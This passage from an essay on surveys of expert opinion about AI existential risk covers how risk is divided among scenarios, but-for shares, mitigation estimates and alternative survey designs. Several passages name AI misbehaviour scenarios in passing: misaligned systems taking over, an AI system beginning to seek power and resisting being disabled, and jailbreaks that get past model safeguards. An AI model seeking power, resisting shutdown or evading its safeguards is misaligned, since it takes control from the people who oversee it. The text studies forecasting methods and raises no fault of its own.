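This correlation is weak, even though the camps could hardly be more divided. If you knew that someone rejected "Superintelligence", you would still know little about which of the other five options they believed in. The spread of the answers rules out camps this extreme, but not milder ones.

Anonymous copies of each person's full set of answers would settle the question and let readers calculate any of the averages above. But respondents had been promised that only the three organisers would see the raw answers. The organisers also spent some time working out which summary figures everyone would agree to make public. Their caution is understandable, because in such a small field colleagues might recognise whoever put the total risk at 100%.

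Simple counts would be safer to publish. The organisers could report how many people rated each scenario most likely, and how the split differs between those who put the total risk above 10% and those who put it below. Readers could then see whether an average of 16% comes from many people who each find a scenario somewhat likely or from one person in six who is nearly certain of it.

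## What the shares can and cannot guide

In a March 2023 comment under the 2020 results, Maxime Riché tried to turn them into advice about which fields to work in. Riché used the scenario probabilities published by Clarke and colleagues and matched each scenario with a field that might make it less likely. By this estimate, work on cooperation (roughly, helping people and countries avoid conflict) was only about half as important as work on "hard" AI alignment, while work on partial or naive alignment was as important as work on hard alignment.

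Clarke doubted that the survey could support such conclusions. The respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no field corresponded to a single scenario. Clarke also thought "improving cooperation" and "hard AI alignment" were too broad to compare usefully, and preferred to compare specific plans. Riché wasn't convinced and answered each point.

### Who had the better of the argument

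Riché was mostly right about uncertainty. The median respondent rated their certainty at only 2 out of 6, but people who have to choose a field this year need some estimate. As Riché replied, uncertainty would be a reason to discard these estimates only if somebody had more reliable information.

Riché added that uncertainty could be a reason to spread effort over several fields. That argument also assumes that the first few researchers in a field achieve more than those who come later, which is plausible. If an extra researcher achieved as much in a crowded field as in an empty one, it would be best to send everyone to the field with the highest expected value, however uncertain the estimate.

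A two-to-one ratio between two scenarios' shares is hard to rely on when respondents' answers vary so much. One respondent might give the first scenario 5% and the second 20%, making the second four times as likely, while another reverses the numbers.

Riché may have been right that the misalignment scenarios overlap little with war and misuse, but even a fairly small overlap can change the ratio between two shares a lot. Suppose misalignment gets 50% and war 15%, and 10 of misalignment's 50 points are for wars that a misaligned system helped to start. If respondents had counted those under war, the split would be 40% to 25%, and misalignment would be 1.6 times as likely as war instead of more than three times.

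Clarke's strongest point was that fields and scenarios don't match one to one. Clarke thought that certain kinds of better cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Riché accepted that a more precise model would help. Such a model would multiply each scenario's share by the fraction of that scenario's risk that a programme would prevent, then add up the results.

Suppose misalignment accounts for 50% of the catastrophe risk, war and misuse for 15% each, and everything else for 20%. Suppose also that a cooperation programme would prevent 20% of the wars and, by easing competition, 10% of the misalignment catastrophes, while an alignment programme would prevent 15% of the misalignment catastrophes and nothing else.

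Cooperation: (0.20 × 15%) + (0.10 × 50%) = 8%

Alignment: 0.15 × 50% = 7.5%

The cooperation programme does slightly more good, even though misalignment's share is more than three times war's. Some of the fractions can also be negative. If the alignment programme gave malicious people more obedient systems and so made misuse catastrophes 10% more likely, its total would fall to 6%. The calculation needs these fractions as well as the shares, and the 2020 organisers asked only for the shares.

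This also means Riché's method probably undervalued cooperation, because it left out cooperation's role in reducing misalignment. Clarke's objection therefore supports Riché's broader suspicion that the field was paying too little attention to anything except alignment.

Riché defended broad comparisons because they take much less work than detailed ones, and asked whether the survey at least showed that alignment, governance, cooperation and limiting misuse were all within a factor of ten of one another in importance. The average shares for the scenarios suggest this. The three misalignment scenarios together had a mean share about three times that of misuse. But many respondents had almost dismissed some scenarios, which the averages don't show. Anyone who gave misalignment 60% and war 5% put them a factor of twelve apart, which is more than Riché's factor of ten.

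Riché used "importance" to mean only the size of the problem, one of three things that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers when it compares causes. The other two, how tractable a problem is and how neglected, can easily reverse a ranking. For example, 1,000 people might work on a problem with a 50% share and 100 on a problem with a 15% share. If doubling the workforce would solve the same fraction of either problem, one more person would do three times as much good on the smaller one.

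### When another cause is waiting

A share can also mislead about the effect of removing a cause completely. In the earlier example of 100 catastrophes, removing any necessary cause prevented the catastrophe because nothing else would have produced the same result. That assumption is often unrealistic, since a world careless enough to let terrorists release an engineered pathogen may also be careless enough to lose control of its AI systems a few years later.

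In a hypothetical set of 100 catastrophes, misuse comes first in 30 and a misaligned system comes first in the other 70. In 20 of the 30 misuse cases, a misaligned system would have taken over soon afterwards if the attack had failed. In the other 70 catastrophes, no misuse would have followed if the misaligned system had failed.

| What happens | Cases | If people stop misuse | If people stop misalignment | If people stop both |
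|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, with nothing to follow | 10 | Averted | Still happens | Averted |
| Misuse, with misalignment to follow | 20 | Happens later | Still happens | Averted |
| Misalignment | 70 | Still happens | Averted | Averted |
| Catastrophes averted | | 10 | 70 | 100 |

A survey that assigned each case to the cause that struck first would correctly report a 30% share for misuse. But work on misuse could by itself remove only 10% of the risk, so a funder who expected it to remove the full 30% would overestimate its effect threefold.

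The but-for shares here are 10% and 70%, which add up to 80%. The 20 cases with a backup cause count toward neither share, because removing either cause alone would not prevent the catastrophe. But-for shares add up to more than 100% when catastrophes need several causes together, and to less than 100% when one cause can substitute for another. If some cases are of each kind, the total may be near 100% by coincidence.

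Stopping misuse also prevents more catastrophes if someone else solves misalignment: 30, rather than 10. Two funders who each studied only their own field would expect to prevent 80 catastrophes between them, and would overlook the 20 that they could prevent only if both succeeded. Even postponing those 20 might be worth something, since the extra years would give people a chance to deal with the misaligned systems.

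Other fields have long dealt with backup causes. Entomologists call deaths from one factor "irreplaceable mortality" if they would not have happened without that factor. *Mortality Dynamics of Spodoptera frugiperda*, a study of a moth that feeds on maize, estimates it for each cause of death among the eggs and young larvae. If a larva eaten by a predator would soon have died of disease anyway, removing the predator would not have saved it.

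Demographers calculate how much longer people would live if nobody died of a particular cause. *Impact of Pregnancy-Related Deaths on Female Life Expectancy in Zambia* does this for deaths in and around pregnancy, and warns that the gain is theoretical. The calculation assumes that a woman's other risks, such as dying in a traffic accident, stay the same.

How often preventing one AI catastrophe would only let another happen depends largely on how dangerous the expert thinks the world is. If misuse and misalignment are independent, and misalignment has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe when nothing else does so first, then misalignment would replace about 5% of prevented misuse catastrophes, which is few enough to ignore. It would replace two-thirds of them, as in the example, only if that chance were 67% or the two dangers tended to occur in the same futures. Weak regulation and intense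 competition could easily cause such an overlap.

The philosopher Adam Elga makes a similar point about independent risks. In one of his cases, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one danger, and reducing that danger does about 24% more good than reducing another. The 24% figure follows if humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the other danger and either risk can be cut by one percentage point. Cutting the larger risk helps in the 99% of futures where humanity survives the smaller one, while cutting the smaller risk helps only in the 80% where humanity survives the larger one. Elga agrees that the difference is modest when humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving each danger. A respondent who puts the total risk at the median of 10% can therefore mostly disregard this effect, but it matters for one who puts the total at 80%.

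Backup causes also matter for the 2020 respondents who had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence", perhaps because they had come to expect another scenario first. Suppose one of them used to expect it in 50 cases out of 100, and now thinks terrorists would strike first in 20 of those 50. The share falls from 50% to 30%, though this respondent still thinks a hostile system is just as likely to take over if nobody else destroys the world first. For someone who is confident that governments will stop the terrorists, the old figure is the better one to plan with.

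### What experts expect mitigation to achieve

A more direct way to inform decisions is to ask how much action would reduce the risk. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to give a second set of ratings on the assumption that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. The table compares the average probabilities of a catastrophe by 2030.

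| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation | Fall in percentage points | Part of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 | 44% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | About 10 | 58% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |

With mitigation, the probabilities for dangerous capabilities and competition fall by about the same number of points, but competition starts lower, so its proportional drop is much larger. Mitigation also changes the order of the risks. Environmental harm isn't among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with mitigation its probability of catastrophe is 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities and weapons. Inequality and unemployment remain at 11%. One expert thought power centralization was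 especially hard to reduce because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

Saeri and colleagues give several reasons for caution before concluding that money should go to slowing the race. The experts may think that some risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them is already under way. Risks that start high also have more room to fall, since one that starts at 8% can't drop by ten points. The study can't separate these explanations. Comparing the proportion of each risk removed, instead of the percentage points, partly addresses the last one, and competition still stands out.

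Another possible explanation is the wording of the mitigation scenario. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. An expert who pictured governments and companies making sensible efforts together was already assuming less of a race, and that assumption removed part of the risk.

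The experts also imagined all the risks being mitigated at once, so the falls don't show what any single measure would do. They can't be added together either, because that could count the same prevented catastrophe twice. For example, a rule that stopped developers from releasing dangerous models too early might account for much of the fall under both competition and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they describe their ranking as one of perceived danger. They propose a separate Delphi study to rate possible mitigations on effectiveness and tractability.

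### Asking leaders where the money should go

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked people due to attend how the field should change its spending. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

For each type of risk, respondents said whether the field should devote fewer or more resources to it "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources devoted to addressing it. Work on making the future go better, beyond survival, averaged +0.51, and takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AI capable of automating most jobs by 2032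 leaned towards devoting more resources to the risk from misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards devoting fewer.

Respondents could also choose up to three areas of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States were the most popular. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

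These answers show where respondents want the field to spend more or less, which may have little to do with how they would divide the risk among scenarios. One respondent wanted the field to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. Another considered all the risks extremely important and answered mainly by how neglected each seemed. So a person could believe that misaligned AI accounts for most of the danger and still want the field to spend less on it. The spending answers are more useful to a funder than shares of risk, provided that all respondents understood the question the same way.

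One commenter suspected that respondents had read the question in different ways. Some may have imagined new money and voted to expand almost everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one area meant less for another. Two people with identical priorities might then score misaligned AI at +1 and −1. An average of −0.14 could easily be a mixture of the two readings, so it's weak evidence that leaders want to cut work on misalignment. The result for human takeover is more reliable, because nearly three-quarters wanted more spent on it whichever way they read the question.

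The same commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook and then presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. In this account, the organisers had also given participants essays by prominent members of the same circle, some of which argued for more attention to human takeover. The commenter guessed that this circle represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. Another critic named several groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers, and thought the main question was whether each group's sharpest critics had attended.

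An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organiser didn't have full data on this. Disagreements about spending were part of the reason for the survey, so many attendees would already have formed a view. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of steering, but it doesn't address the narrow choice of guests, which would limit the results even if nobody had read the essays.

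### Telling respondents how to count

The cheapest improvement to a survey of shares is to tell respondents what to do with mixed cases. A specimen:

> *Divide 100% among these scenarios. If a catastrophe fits more than one, count it under the one that began first.*

This adds one sentence to the form and makes the answers easier to compare with those of later surveys that use the same sentence. The organisers could check whether people follow the rule by having them sort two or three short stories before the main question. They could also give a random half of the respondents a different rule to see how much the shares depend on it. With 75 respondents, however, they could detect only a large effect.

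The disadvantage is that much of the result depends on the rule. For example, a "began first" rule favours competition. Organisers who want to know what to prevent would do better to ask about prevention.

### Asking what would have prevented it

*Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* contrasts a vague claim, that X happened because Y did, with a precise one, that X would not have occurred unless Y did. A but-for question uses the precise version:

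> *Assume that AI causes an existential catastrophe before 2100. For each factor below, how likely is it that humanity would have avoided every existential catastrophe until 2100 without that factor? Your answers need not add up to 100%.*

The words "every existential catastrophe" account for backup causes. In the example with 30 misuse cases, a respondent who read the question carefully would give misuse 10%, because in the other 20 cases humanity would have escaped the misuse catastrophe but suffered a different one.

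Rob Bensinger's 2021 poll came close to this form. According to *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, his post announcing it, one question was how likely it was that too little technical research on AI safety would leave the future drastically worse than it might have been. The median answer was 20%, compared with 30% for the poll's other question, about AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them want. Respondents may have given the lower figure because they thought more research would not prevent some of those failures, perhaps because a company in a hurry would ignore it. The 20% is the more useful figure for a funder of research.

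But-for questions take more thought than ordinary ones, since respondents have to imagine a world without the factor. "Without misuse" is fairly clear, but "without competition" might mean that companies never raced, or only that two governments agreed to slow down for a year. The answers could differ a lot, so the organisers have to describe the alternative for each factor. They also have to give up the pie chart, which makes the results harder to publicise.

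### Asking about combinations

Respondents can give both the total and the overlaps if the organisers list every combination of causes:

> *Divide 100% among the following sets of necessary causes: misalignment only; misuse only; misalignment and competition; misuse and competition; and so on.*

The organisers would need to offer the 15 combinations of four factors, plus an option for catastrophes in which no single factor was necessary. The 20 cases with a backup would go under that option. Adding a fifth factor would raise the number of combinations from 15 to 31.

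The length of the list is only part of the cost. The pull towards an even split could also do more damage here than on a short list. Each factor appears in eight of the fifteen combinations, so a completely even split makes every factor necessary in 53% of catastrophes. Take a respondent who believes that war is necessary in 10% of them. With the pull of 0.3 used earlier, their answers would imply

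(0.3 × 53%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 23%

A shorter version would let respondents list the three or four combinations they consider most likely and group the rest on a single line, though people tend to assign too little probability to whatever a list leaves out.

### Asking about one intervention at a time

None of these designs shows whether a particular policy is worth adopting. For that, the organisers can name the policy and ask for the total risk with and without it:

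> *What is the probability of an existential catastrophe before 2100 if present policies continue? What would it be if, from 2028, every country with large AI data centres required independent safety tests before a model's release?*

Respondents don't have to sort catastrophes into categories, and a policy that reduces three kinds of risk automatically gets credit for reducing all three.

The clearest example so far concerns a smaller disaster. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies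 protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. By these medians, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

Answers like these can stay useful after other forecasts have failed. The median expert also estimated a 1.5% risk if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The 1.5% estimate still stood, and it had become more urgent because its condition had been met.

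A conditional probability may reflect more than the effect of the policy. Countries might adopt strict safety tests because a frightening accident had just happened, or because they already trusted one another. A respondent who imagines such worlds will give a risk that partly reflects the accident or the trust. The organisers can reduce this problem by asking respondents to assume that everything else is as they would have expected until the day the policy starts.

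Researchers can get more detail by breaking a danger into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate how much an AI model of a given ability would help at particular points in a scenario, such as a cyberattack for ransom. The experts give a best guess with an interval, discuss their reasons and then revise. A policymaker can then see which step a safeguard affects and how much that changes the outcome.

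*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls expert elicitation costly and slow and notes that few people know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. Some participants worried about replacing experts with AI models, because the idea is new and lacks empirical support, but there was also strong interest in testing it. One difficulty, suggested by Kauk's results, is that a model's estimate may largely repeat what human experts have already published.

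### Talking to people first

Interviews are the best way to find out what respondents mean by a scenario. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer held 17 semi-structured conversations with AI safety experts, on the reasoning that many opinions in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. A useful question for this purpose would be:

> *Describe the AI catastrophe you consider most likely, step by step. At which steps could somebody have stopped it, and how?*

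An interview answer gives the order of events, the necessary causes and any backups, which a percentage leaves out. Interviews take longer per person, but Clarke thought that interviewing a substantial fraction of this small field might take less time overall than a survey, because the organisers wouldn't need to perfect every question in advance.

Researchers can also use interviews to write better forecasting questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. The interviewers turned these events into 75 questions with definite answers. One question is whether a developer will have to spend over $5 million trying to disable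 or destroy an AI system that has begun to seek power.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move them. Both matter. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 10%, and would move to 30% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 5% if it didn't. The expected size of the change is

(0.20 × 20) + (0.80 × 5) = 8 percentage points

If an event would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected change in the estimate is less than a fifth of a percentage point. By a more elaborate measure of this kind, the interview questions due to be resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative question was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and the response being ineffective.

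Conditional trees don't produce shares, but they show which evidence would change which respondents' minds. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities or whether alignment had succeeded. Attributing a catastrophe to a cause is difficult here too, because the definition of extinction required AI to be "a proximate cause", and respondents may have disagreed about whether a nuclear war fought on an AI system's advice would count.

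The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues consider the full procedure suitable only for especially valuable, well-funded topics, and recommend shorter interviews that yield one or two questions each.
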